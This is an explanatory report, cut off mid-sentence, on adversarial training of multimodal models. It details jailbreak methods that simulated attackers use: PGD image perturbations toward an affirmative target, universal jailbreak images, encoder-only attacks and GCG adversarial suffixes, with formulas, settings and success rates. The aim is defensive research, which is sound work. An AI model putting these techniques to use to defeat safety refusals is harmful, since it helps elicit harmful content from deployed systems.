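# Simulated image and suffix attacks in the safety training of multimodal models

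## Why safety training uses simulated attacks

The multimodal models in this report are language models that take images as well as text and produce text. Developers give them safety training, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and still answer ordinary ones. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand and find others by computer search. The search may change an image's pixels by amounts too small to notice, or it may produce an adversarial suffix, a string of nonsense tokens (the word fragments a language model works with) added to the end of the request.

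A developer can run the same searches against its own model and then train the model to refuse despite the attacks they find. These attacks are called simulated because they stand in for a real attacker's, and the method is called adversarial training. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as first simulating failures and then training the model to correct them. The searches take a lot of computation and the training can make a model worse at its ordinary work, so whether the method is justified depends on what ordinary safety training fails to fix.

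### From image and text to an answer

LLaVA-1.5 is an open model that researchers in this area attack and defend more or less by default. When a user uploads a photograph and types a question about it, the photograph enters the model at 336 by 336 pixels. A vision encoder, the network that turns an image into feature vectors, divides the photograph into a 24 by 24 grid and produces one vector per cell, 576 in all (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). A projector then converts each of these into a vector of the kind the language model uses for words. The projector was a single matrix in the first LLaVA (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) and is a small two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5 (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The converted vectors, or visual tokens, go in front of the typed question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls this arrangement a minimal template for such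 models. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time.

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, put the whole route in one line:

$$O = F_v(x_{img}), \qquad O' = F_p(O), \qquad y \sim F_t(\phi(O', x_{txt}))$$

Here $F_v$ is the vision encoder, $F_p$ the projector, $F_t$ the language model, $\phi$ the operation that joins visual and text tokens, and $y$ the answer.

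Multimodal models connect images to text in different ways. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that use a projector, as LLaVA does, from models that use learned queries to extract a compressed summary of the image and models that mix image and text inside many of the language model's layers. The newer open model in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) keeps the encoder, the small connecting network and the language model, and also feeds visual features into several of the language model's layers. These differences matter less to an attacker than the fact that, in all of these designs, every step from the pixels to the probabilities of the answer is differentiable. Anyone who has the weights can therefore compute, for every pixel, which direction of change makes a chosen answer more likely.

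An attacker can therefore alter the image's pixels. They can also alter the typed text, though effective changes are harder to search for because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted by small amounts. In a typographic attack, the attacker writes the harmful request into the picture as readable text, which requires no gradients. Someone who can only send images and text can't reach the vectors between the projector and the language model, but a developer can alter them directly. This alteration, called an embedding perturbation, is a substitute for the other attacks that takes less compute.

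What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. White-box access means having the weights and gradients, as anyone who downloads LLaVA-1.5 does. Black-box access means seeing only the outputs, as a customer of a commercial chatbot does. Grey-box access is in between. For example, an attacker might know only which public vision encoder a product uses. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), tabulates 65 works, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box, and 9 a mixture. A developer always has white-box access to its own model, so it can simulate stronger attacks than most outsiders could carry out.

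### What ordinary safety training teaches

Ordinary safety training uses examples and preferences. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it generates answers, and a second model trained on human judgments scores them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. In multimodal models, safety training is often added after the model is otherwise finished. VLGuard, a common dataset for this, pairs harmful images and questions with safe replies.

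*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained text models with their base versions, which had no safety training, token by token on harmful answers. It found that the two differed mostly over the first few tokens. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but when the researchers forced its replies to begin with a refusal phrase, that share dropped to 2.1% with the most effective phrase. When they started the safety-trained models' replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

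They explain that models are never trained to recover from a harmful opening. Nobody writes examples in which the assistant starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't penalized for what would follow one. The models they studied were text models with 7 billion parameters and are now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls the safety alignment of current language models shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this and includes no new survey of models.

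The evidence is more direct for multimodal models. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA on VLGuard. The resulting model withstood a typographic attack but failed against an optimised image and an optimised suffix. In *Adversary-Aware DPO*, Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) also found that safety fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 helped much more against black-box attacks than against white-box ones, and that DPO did only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to the patterns such methods learn from their training data. That explanation seems right but incomplete. An optimiser starts from the finished model and searches for inputs missing from the safety dataset, which samples the requests people are likely to send.

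With images there are a great many such inputs, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why for simple classifiers. If a single linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by $\epsilon m n$. Larger images have more inputs, so the same tiny shift per input changes the output more. A LLaVA-1.5 image has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values. If each value can move by at most 8/255 of its range, the limit Lu and colleagues set, the output can still move by about 10,600 times the average weight size. A vision encoder is not a single linear unit, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the sum of these small shifts to matter.

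Image attacks therefore came first. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reported that image perturbations easily made multimodal models produce prohibited output, while optimised text attacks were still too weak to break text models reliably. It also warned that the failure of these text attacks did not show the models were safe, since brute force found working text inputs that the optimisers had missed. A better text search appeared about a month later.

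### The loss that image and suffix attacks share

That search came from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their objective has since become the usual one for suffixes, and image attacks commonly use the same form. The attacker picks an affirmative target $y^\star$, the compliant opening of an answer, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

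$$\mathcal{L}_{att} = -\log p_\theta(y^\star \mid x_{img}, x_{txt}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p_\theta(y^\star_i \mid x_{img}, x_{txt}, y^\star_{<i})$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens in the target and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. An image attack lowers this number by changing pixels and leaving the text alone. A suffix attack lowers it by changing the tokens after the request.

Suppose the target has ten tokens and the model, inclined to refuse, gives the first one a probability of 0.001. Once that token is in place, each of the other nine has a probability of 0.9. The loss is about 7.9, and the first token accounts for 6.9 of it. An attack that raises the first token's probability to 0.9 as well reduces the loss to about 1.1. Nearly all the resistance in this example is at the first token, where Qi and colleagues found safety training concentrated.

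Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting only the opening of the answer, even though the attacker wants all of it. A harmful request has many possible answers, so the model might never produce the particular one chosen as a target. A full answer also fits only one request, while they wanted a single suffix that would work on many. They found that a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The target opening restates the request because, if it were only "Sure", a suffix could succeed by changing the subject to something harmless. Yin and colleagues mention a further convenience for developers, who don't have to write out full harmful answers to train against.

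The compliant opening is still a proxy for a harmful answer. Yin and colleagues point out that an attack can make this opening more likely, yet the model may still refuse. A low loss makes a harmful answer more likely but does not guarantee it.

### Training against the worst input

If a search can find inputs that defeat the refusals, the obvious remedy is to put the search inside the training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this its standard form. For a training set of $N$ examples it comes to:

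$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

For each training example $x_i$ with correct output $y_i$, the inner loop searches an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, such as all changes within the perturbation budget, for the change $\delta_i$ that maximizes the model's loss $L$. The outer loop then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the average loss on these worst inputs. The inner loop then runs again, because the updated model has different weak spots.

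Training on simulated attacks began with image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network that recognises handwritten digits against a one-step attack, which was fast enough to repeat throughout training. The network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks they trained with random noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of attacked digits wrong, so the benefit came from searching for inputs that cause errors rather than from altering the images at all. Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps while keeping the total change to the image within a set limit. Under the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy stayed above 89% for their digit classifier and was 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

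If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ works, but attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$ still might. The guarantee also depends on the inner loop coming close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues had only experimental evidence that it does. They restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points and kept reaching similar losses. In 2023, Zou and colleagues doubted that this approach would carry over to language models. They wrote that practitioners in computer vision almost never used such defences, which were slow, reduced accuracy on clean inputs and usually stopped only a narrow class of attack.

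Researchers carried it over all the same, with changes. A classifier should give the same label when someone perturbs its input. For language models, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain, the aim is that no prompt should draw out harmful content, whatever the prompt looks like. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write out the objective that Mazeika and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024. With $r$ for a refusal and $(u, a)$ for an ordinary question and its answer, it reads:

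$$\min_{\theta} \; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid \hat{x}) + \log(1 - p_\theta(y^\star \mid \hat{x}))\big] \; - \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid u)\big]$$

The inner loop supplies $\hat{x}$, the allowed version of the harmful request that makes the harmful target $y^\star$ most likely. The first bracket rewards refusing $\hat{x}$ and penalises the harmful reply. The last term keeps the model useful, since a model could satisfy the other terms by refusing everything. This is no longer strictly a min-max problem, because the attacker maximises the probability of $y^\star$ while the trainer minimises a different sum, but the two still alternate in the same way. Yin et al. (SafeMLLM), Weng et al. (ADPO) and Lu et al. (ProEAT) published multimodal versions in 2025.

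The limit on $\mathcal{S}$ also carried over. Hu and colleagues note that a model may refuse an elaborately optimised string but comply when someone translates the same request into another language or puts it in the past tense.

### Success rates and outside testers

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts judged to have drawn a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues use this term only for attacked inputs, and use "harmfulness rate" for the same share when there is no attack.

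Attack success rates are hardly comparable when they come from different judges. In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the output contained none of a list of phrases, which included "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "illegal" and "Hello!". This rule counts gibberish as a success, and it counts a fully harmful answer as a failure if the answer mentions in passing that the act is illegal. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the outputs instead.

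The choice of attack matters as much. Lu and colleagues tested a VLGuard-trained LLaVA-1.5 on JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark of 28,000 jailbreaks. None of the typographic image attacks succeeded, but 50% of the text template attacks did. These attacks are static, meaning they were fixed before anyone built the defence. An adaptive attack is one that the tester redesigns or re-optimises against the defence under test. Yin and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker who gets the model's weights after safety training and uses them to compute new images and suffixes. The attacker's access to the model also affects measured robustness. Mądry and colleagues' photograph classifier was 46% accurate under white-box attack and more than 64% accurate when the attacks came from other networks.

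External red-teaming is testing by people outside the developer's team who try to make the model misbehave. A developer might give a security firm two weeks with an unreleased model. The firm's testers could photograph handwritten notes, invent a role-play, or spread a request over several turns of conversation. They may also run optimisers if they have the access. They aren't restricted to an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, and they can drop an approach when it stops working and try something the developer never thought to simulate.

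## Generating image perturbations with gradients

For images, the inner loop of adversarial training almost always uses projected gradient descent (PGD). The developer freezes the model's weights, which ordinary training would adjust, and adjusts the pixels instead. PGD takes only a few lines of code, but it is harder to decide what objective to optimise the pixels for and how far to let them change.

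### One step of PGD

Let $x$ be the clean image, $\delta$ the perturbation, $\epsilon$ the budget and $\alpha$ the step size. One step is:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}_{att}(x+\delta_t)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker starts from $\delta_0 = 0$, or from random values inside the budget. They pass the image and the harmful request through the model and compute the loss $\mathcal{L}_{att}$, the negative log-probability of the compliant opening. Backpropagation through the language model, the projector and the vision encoder gives the gradient for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each value by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. It then clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original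 and to the valid range of 0 to 255. The next step starts from the altered image.

Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient because it made the step size easier to choose. The sign also suits a limit that applies to each pixel value separately. Moving one value by the full amount doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so there is no reason to move a value less because its gradient is weak.

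Suppose a single colour value in a photograph is 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value may then range from 112 to 128. Over seven steps it might go like this:

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value after the move | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | − | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | + | 122 | 122 |
| 4 | − | 124 | 124 |
| 5 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 6 | − | 128 | 128 |
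| 7 | − | 130 | 128 |

The sign flips at step 3 because the effect of this value depends on all the others, which have also changed. From step 7, clipping holds the value at 128 for as long as the gradient is negative. If the sign changes, the value drops back to 126. A value that began at 252 would have stopped at 255, the top of the valid range, before it reached the limit of the budget. One backward pass gives the signs for all 338,688 values of a LLaVA-1.5 image.

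Mądry and colleagues trained their classifier of small colour photographs using seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Other published settings are harder to interpret, because software usually rescales pixels to run from 0 to 1 and papers don't always say which scale they mean, so anyone repeating the experiments has to work out the units first. Lu and colleagues report a budget of 8/255 and "a step size of 10", which could mean 10/255, making one step larger than the whole budget, or ten steps, in which case the step size is missing. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) gives a step size of 0.1 for an attack on Meta's own safety classifier for conversations about images. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 25 pixel levels. With a budget of 8, a step that large would move every value from one edge of its range to the other, so PGD couldn't make fine adjustments.

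The one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues trained against is the first round of this procedure with $\alpha = \epsilon$. It requires much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, networks trained on it overfitted to the narrow set of images it produces and had no resistance to PGD. At small budgets, the loss was close enough to linear that one step found nearly the same images as many steps. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026), which uses perturbed images to correct false image descriptions, also chose PGD, because the one-step attack failed more often and the Carlini–Wagner attack, a more elaborate optimiser, required too much computation. Weng and colleagues list their use of only PGD as a limitation.

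### What to push the image towards

The attacker wants the model to give an answer that contains harmful content. Jain and colleagues write this as maximising the probability that the output contains such content. PGD can't maximise that probability directly, because the model samples its answer token by token and a judge then reads it, and neither step has a useful gradient. Every objective in use is therefore a proxy for that probability.

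Weng and colleagues take theirs from the preference data that DPO already needs, in which the rejected answer $y_r$ to each harmful request is the harmful one. For each request they search for the perturbation that makes the rejected answer most likely:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x_{img} + \delta,\; x_{txt}) \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \text{ and every pixel valid}$$

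Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. This method simulates an attacker who has the weights and computes an image for a specific request they want answered. The gradient passes through the whole model, including the layers that produce the refusal, so the search can target the refusal directly.

The first token makes up a smaller share of the loss when the target is a long rejected answer. In the earlier ten-token example, it accounted for 6.9 of a total loss of 7.9. If the target is a full answer of 200 tokens with the same probabilities, the other 199 contribute about 21. Most of the loss then comes from tokens the model would already produce readily, and an optimiser can reduce it by making those tokens more likely while the refusal at the start stays in place. A short affirmative target avoids this problem. Neither version simulates an attacker who also changes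 the text, since the words of the request stay fixed.

The method of Lu and colleagues, ProEAT (another version of the paper calls it E²AT), begins with an objective that involves no harmful text at all. In its first stage, PGD looks for the image whose projected features lie furthest from those of the clean image:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\| F_p(F_v(x_{img}+\delta)) - F_p(F_v(x_{img})) \big\|_2^2$$

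Each step takes little compute because the gradient is backpropagated from the projector without passing through the language model. The developer also needs no requests or target answers. At the clean image, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and a search that starts from $\delta_0 = 0$ never moves. The search therefore needs a random start, which is optional when using a harmful target. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which attacks the features of a vision encoder in the same way, draws every starting value uniformly from within the budget.

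This objective simulates an attacker who wants to garble what the language model receives from the image. It rewards large changes to the features in any direction and does not favour those that weaken a refusal, so the perturbation that moves the features furthest may just make the model call a dog a lamp. Lu and colleagues seem to have recognised this limitation, because their later, joint stage uses a loss on a harmful target $y^\star$. As printed, the formula for that stage compares the projector's output with $y^\star$, but the projector outputs vectors and $y^\star$ is text. The loss is therefore presumably computed through the language model, as in the paper's earlier definition of a jailbreak.

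Both of these methods compute a new perturbation for each image. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, made a single image to go with any request. (Qi also led the study of refusal openings described above.) They collected 66 derogatory sentences $y_i$ about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole, and looked for the image $x'$ that makes all of them likely:

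$$\min_{x' \in \mathcal{B}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x')$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is either the set of images within the budget around a photograph of a panda or the set of all valid images. The search took 5,000 steps, with eight sentences at a time. No request appears in the loss. The attacker adds one afterwards, when they use the image.

Qi and colleagues tested the perturbed images on MiniGPT-4, an open model with 13 billion parameters, using 40 harmful instructions they wrote themselves. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and read them all. With the plain panda photograph, the model complied with 50.1% of the instructions about violence and crime, and with a panda perturbed by up to 16/255 it complied with 80.0%. For disinformation, the rate rose from 48.9% to 58.9% at the same limit, and to 91.1% with no limit on the perturbation. The 66 sentences cover neither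 subject. Qi and colleagues explain this generalisation by analogy with prompt tuning, a standard technique that fits a model to a task by optimising an input instead of the weights. On this account, the image acts as a few examples of misbehaviour and the model generalises from them.

A universal image simulates an attack in which someone makes one image and posts it for others to attach to any request. The loss used to optimise the image contains no request, so the search doesn't measure whether the model still refuses a particular one. Universal images are also poorly suited to the inner loop of training, because thousands of steps produce only one training image, which a model could learn to recognise without becoming any more robust.

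### How vulnerable untrained models are

Weng and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B before giving it any safety training of their own. A universal image made with Qi and colleagues' method had an attack success rate of 64.5% on 200 harmful requests. Images optimised separately for each request, starting from a blank picture, reached 84.0%. The rates for the newer LLaVA-1.6-7B were 33.5% and 48.5%.

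One would expect the universal image to do worse. If $\ell_i(\delta)$ is the log-probability of the harmful target for request $i$ under perturbation $\delta$, then

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\delta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta_i}\; \ell_i(\delta_i)$$

because a separate perturbation for each request can always copy the shared one, and can usually improve on it. But the two attacks also differed in their target texts, so the gap of about 20 points isn't a clean measure of what sharing one image costs.

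A larger problem is that the results don't include the same 200 requests with an ordinary image. MiniGPT-4 complied with half the violent instructions when given an unaltered image of a panda, so some of LLaVA's 84.0% may not be due to the attack.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, did measure the baseline. This was one of the first studies to treat an adversarial image as a general way of controlling a multimodal model. They optimised one image over a large set of user inputs so that the model would show a chosen behaviour whatever the user typed. Jailbreaking was one such behaviour, with the usual affirmative target. Another was printing an exact string, such as a link to a malicious website, and another was answering as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Their model was a LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and for jailbreaks they judged the answers to 100 unseen requests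 by hand. The success rates by budget were:

| Budget | Jailbreak | Exact string | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 76% | 94% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 99% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 92% | 99% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| No limit | 64% | 100% | 85% |

On this model, the attack causes nearly all of the harm. The jailbreak success rate rises sharply between perturbation budgets of 2/255, where jailbreaks rarely work, and 4/255, where they mostly do. Eliciting the false fact about the Eiffel Tower takes a much larger budget, so a budget large enough to simulate one kind of misbehaviour can be too small for another.

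The fall to 64% with no limit looks odd, since an unlimited search could have found any of the images above it in the table. Bailey and colleagues suspect overfitting. In the failures they looked at, the model seemed to reproduce the compliant opening exactly but then not answer the request. If they are right, a stronger optimiser made a worse attack because it got better at the proxy, and a developer who watches only the loss would not notice.

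### Attacks on the vision encoder alone

Most of a multimodal model's parameters are in its language model, so most of the computation in a PGD step goes into backpropagating through it. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) compute gradients through the vision encoder only, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models they attacked. The loss is a distance between feature vectors. PGD can increase the distance from the clean image's features, much as in ProEAT's first stage, or reduce the distance to another image's features. An attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B took about 100 seconds on one high-end GPU, while optimising through the whole model still hadn't succeeded after more than 20 minutes.

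Making a model misdescribe an image was much easier than steering it towards a particular description. At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, pushing the features away from the original gave a wrong description at least 93% of the time on all four models. Pulling them towards a randomly chosen target image gave a description of that target in 41% of cases on Granite-Vision and only 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. A jailbreak has to steer the model towards a particular output, so the first stage of ProEAT trains against the easier, untargeted kind of attack.

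These success rates measure how often the models described an image wrongly. Zini and colleagues asked each model for one sentence about the image and had a small language model compare the sentences. The gradient never reached the layers that produce refusals, and the prompts didn't ask for anything harmful. Using such an attack as a jailbreak would require target features that already draw out a harmful answer, which may be difficult when the answer depends on an instruction. Bailey and colleagues tried to make an image work as a text prompt by bringing its features close to the prompt's. They failed, as another group had before them, because image features and text features are too far apart.

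What makes encoder attacks more than a cheap approximation is that many products build on public encoders or similar ones. Jain and colleagues point out that multimodal models inherit the weaknesses of the encoders inside them. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, optimise an image against several public encoders at once, so that it resembles a chosen target to all of them:

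$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}\big(E_i(x+\delta),\; E_i(x_{target})\big)$$

Here $E_i$ is one of $M$ encoders and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike two sets of features are. With five encoders, their strongest version made Claude Opus 5.5 describe the target instead of the real picture in 72.1% of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 50.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 36.8%. All three are current commercial models whose weights the researchers didn't have. So these perturbations still change how the best models interpret images. The experiment did not test whether they can also change what those models refuse to say.

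Encoder-only perturbations take little compute to generate, and developers can train on the resulting images to make a model's perception more stable. They provide weak evidence about refusals, and training on them alone would largely fail to simulate the attacks of Qi and colleagues.

### Choosing the settings

Of all the settings, the budget has the strongest arguments for both small and large values. A small budget, such as the 8/255 of Lu and colleagues, guarantees that the perturbed image still shows the same thing as the clean one, so the right answer doesn't change. Judging by *Image Hijacks*, 8/255 is also well above the level at which jailbreaks start to work on a LLaVA model. *Beyond Language Priors* tried budgets from 4/255 to 64/255 on 50 images and settled on 16/255, because smaller ones needed too many steps and larger ones left visible noise.

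Visible noise is a drawback only for an attacker who needs to hide the perturbation. Qi and colleagues point out that jailbreakers don't, because they send the image themselves. Bailey and colleagues likewise call the unlimited case the most relevant one for jailbreaks. Small budgets fit a different threat, in which an attacker gives an altered image to an unsuspecting user. Robustness also may not extend far past the budget used in training, as the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier fell sharply just beyond it. I think a developer who worries mainly about jailbreaks therefore has good reason to include some perturbations of unlimited size, even though published training recipes favour small ones.

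The number of steps determines most of the computation an attack needs. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a few steps, and raising the attack on their trained photograph classifier from 7 steps to 20 lowered its accuracy only from 50.0% to 45.8%. Attacks on multimodal models tend to run longer. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* uses between 100 steps at 1/255 and 500 at 8/255. Weng and colleagues train on 200 harmful image and text pairs. Five passes through that set would take 10,000 forward and backward passes with ten PGD steps per pair, or five million with 5,000 steps per pair. They don't state the budget or the number of steps they trained with, which makes their results hard to reproduce exactly.

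Stopping the search early saves some computation. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* caps the search at 100 steps and ends it as soon as the attack succeeds. However, the resulting images barely succeed, so a model trained on them is exposed to weaker attacks than the same search could have found.

A better starting point saves more steps. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network to propose a perturbation from the clean image and the target image, which a gradient attack then refined. On six open models, 50 steps from this start succeeded 63.4% of the time, against 61.6% for 300 steps from a random one. Their attacks change image descriptions on models the attacker can't inspect, so the saving may be different for jailbreaks on a developer's own model. The network also has to be trained at the perturbation limit it will be used with. When they shrank its 16/255 perturbations to 8/255, success fell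 to 5.3% at best, while a network trained at 8/255 reached 22.1%.

Weng and colleagues use several kinds of base image. Of their 200 pairs, 80 come with their own images, 40 combine a text request with a blank image, and 80 use typographic or generated pictures. A blank image isolates the perturbation because it has no other content, and it suits requests that don't involve a picture. But if the blank is pure black or pure white, half the perturbation budget is wasted, because every value is already at one end of the valid range and can move in only one direction. Natural photographs are closer to what users send, and training on them teaches the model to refuse without relying on a blank background as a sign of an attack. Lu and colleagues pair 520 harmful questions with photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection.

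Optimising a separate image for each request suits training because the min-max objective uses the worst perturbation of each example, and a few gradient steps per example take a manageable amount of compute. Universal images are still worth including occasionally, because people can share them and a model trained only on per-request perturbations may not resist them.

Developers must also choose whether to compute perturbations afresh or store them. Stored images can be reused without further optimization, and a team can inspect them and repeat a run exactly. But they target the model's weights at the time they were computed. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that jailbreak images made with gradients overfit to the model used to make them. A few weight updates change a model less than swapping it for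 another, so stored images become less effective during training, though probably gradually. Mądry and colleagues drew a new random start each time an example recurred, and found no benefit in running several starts at once. Weng and colleagues also recompute the perturbation at every training iteration. A developer with limited compute could refine stored perturbations with a few new steps, which takes less computation than starting over and still targets the current weights.

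## Generating adversarial text suffixes

A suffix search lowers the same loss as an image attack, but it can't use PGD because tokens can't change by small amounts. A pixel value can move from 120 to 122, and the gradient predicts fairly well how such a small change will affect the loss. With text, an attacker can only replace one token with another, whose vector may be far away, and the gradient describes the loss only near the current point. The attacker can therefore use the gradient to find replacements that might help, but has to try them to see whether they do.

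The language model in LLaVA-1.5 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A 20-token suffix therefore has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and there are $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible suffixes. Newer models have larger vocabularies. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) gives a figure of 262,000 tokens for Google's Gemma 3, which makes 5.2 million single-token swaps for a suffix of the same length. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) still calls gradient-based text attacks unreliable, because the space of inputs is so large and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably.

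### Greedy coordinate gradient

The standard search is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced along with their affirmative target. It represents each suffix token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one for the chosen token and zeros for the rest. The model multiplies this list by its table of token vectors, so the loss has a derivative with respect to every entry, including the zeros. If $e_{i,v}$ is the entry for token $v$ at position $i$, the predicted effect of replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is:

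$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{att} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{att}}{\partial e_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{att}}{\partial e_{i,a}}$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for all 640,000 swaps. With the published settings, each step of the search then goes as follows:

1. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient, which makes 5,120 swaps.
2. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlist.
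3. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting suffixes to get its actual loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start the next step from it.

Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a suffix of two tokens that is currently "A A", with a loss of 3.0. There are four real swaps:

| Suffix after the swap | Loss the gradient predicts | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| B A | 1.8 | 3.4 |
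| C A | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| A B | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| A C | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Suppose the search shortlists one token per position, which gives B A and A C, and tries both. B A looked best from the gradient but raises the loss, so the search keeps A C. It never tries A B, the best swap of the four, because the gradient wrongly ranked it below A C. A longer shortlist would have included A B but required more evaluations. The next step needs a new gradient, since changing the second token also changes how the first one affects the loss.

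An older method, AutoPrompt, picks a single position in advance and tries replacements only there. In the example, it might have picked the first position and found only B A. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat print exact harmful strings. AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the strings and GCG on 57%.

GCG is still far from a perfect search. In the same experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, separate searches for 100 harmful requests succeeded on 56% of them, while a single suffix optimised over 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 other requests. With an ideal search, separate suffixes would do at least as well as a shared one, just as separate images would. The two sets of 100 requests differed, and the shared search used more computation, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GCG often misses suffixes that exist. Mądry and colleagues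 found that 100,000 restarts of PGD ended at similar losses, which gave them some reason to think that it came near the worst case. A developer who trains against GCG has no comparable evidence for the inner loop.

### What one suffix costs

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates a step, so one suffix took 256,000 model evaluations and 500 backward passes. A ten-step PGD attack on an image takes ten forward and ten backward passes.

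*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, puts the search time at 20 minutes per suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre GPU. One full search for each of the 520 questions that Lu and colleagues train on would take 173 hours on one A100, and the suffixes would start to go out of date at the next weight update.

Shorter suffixes make the search somewhat cheaper. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that developers can train on much shorter suffixes than the ones they want to resist. They proved a bound on the error of a trained model under attack that depends on

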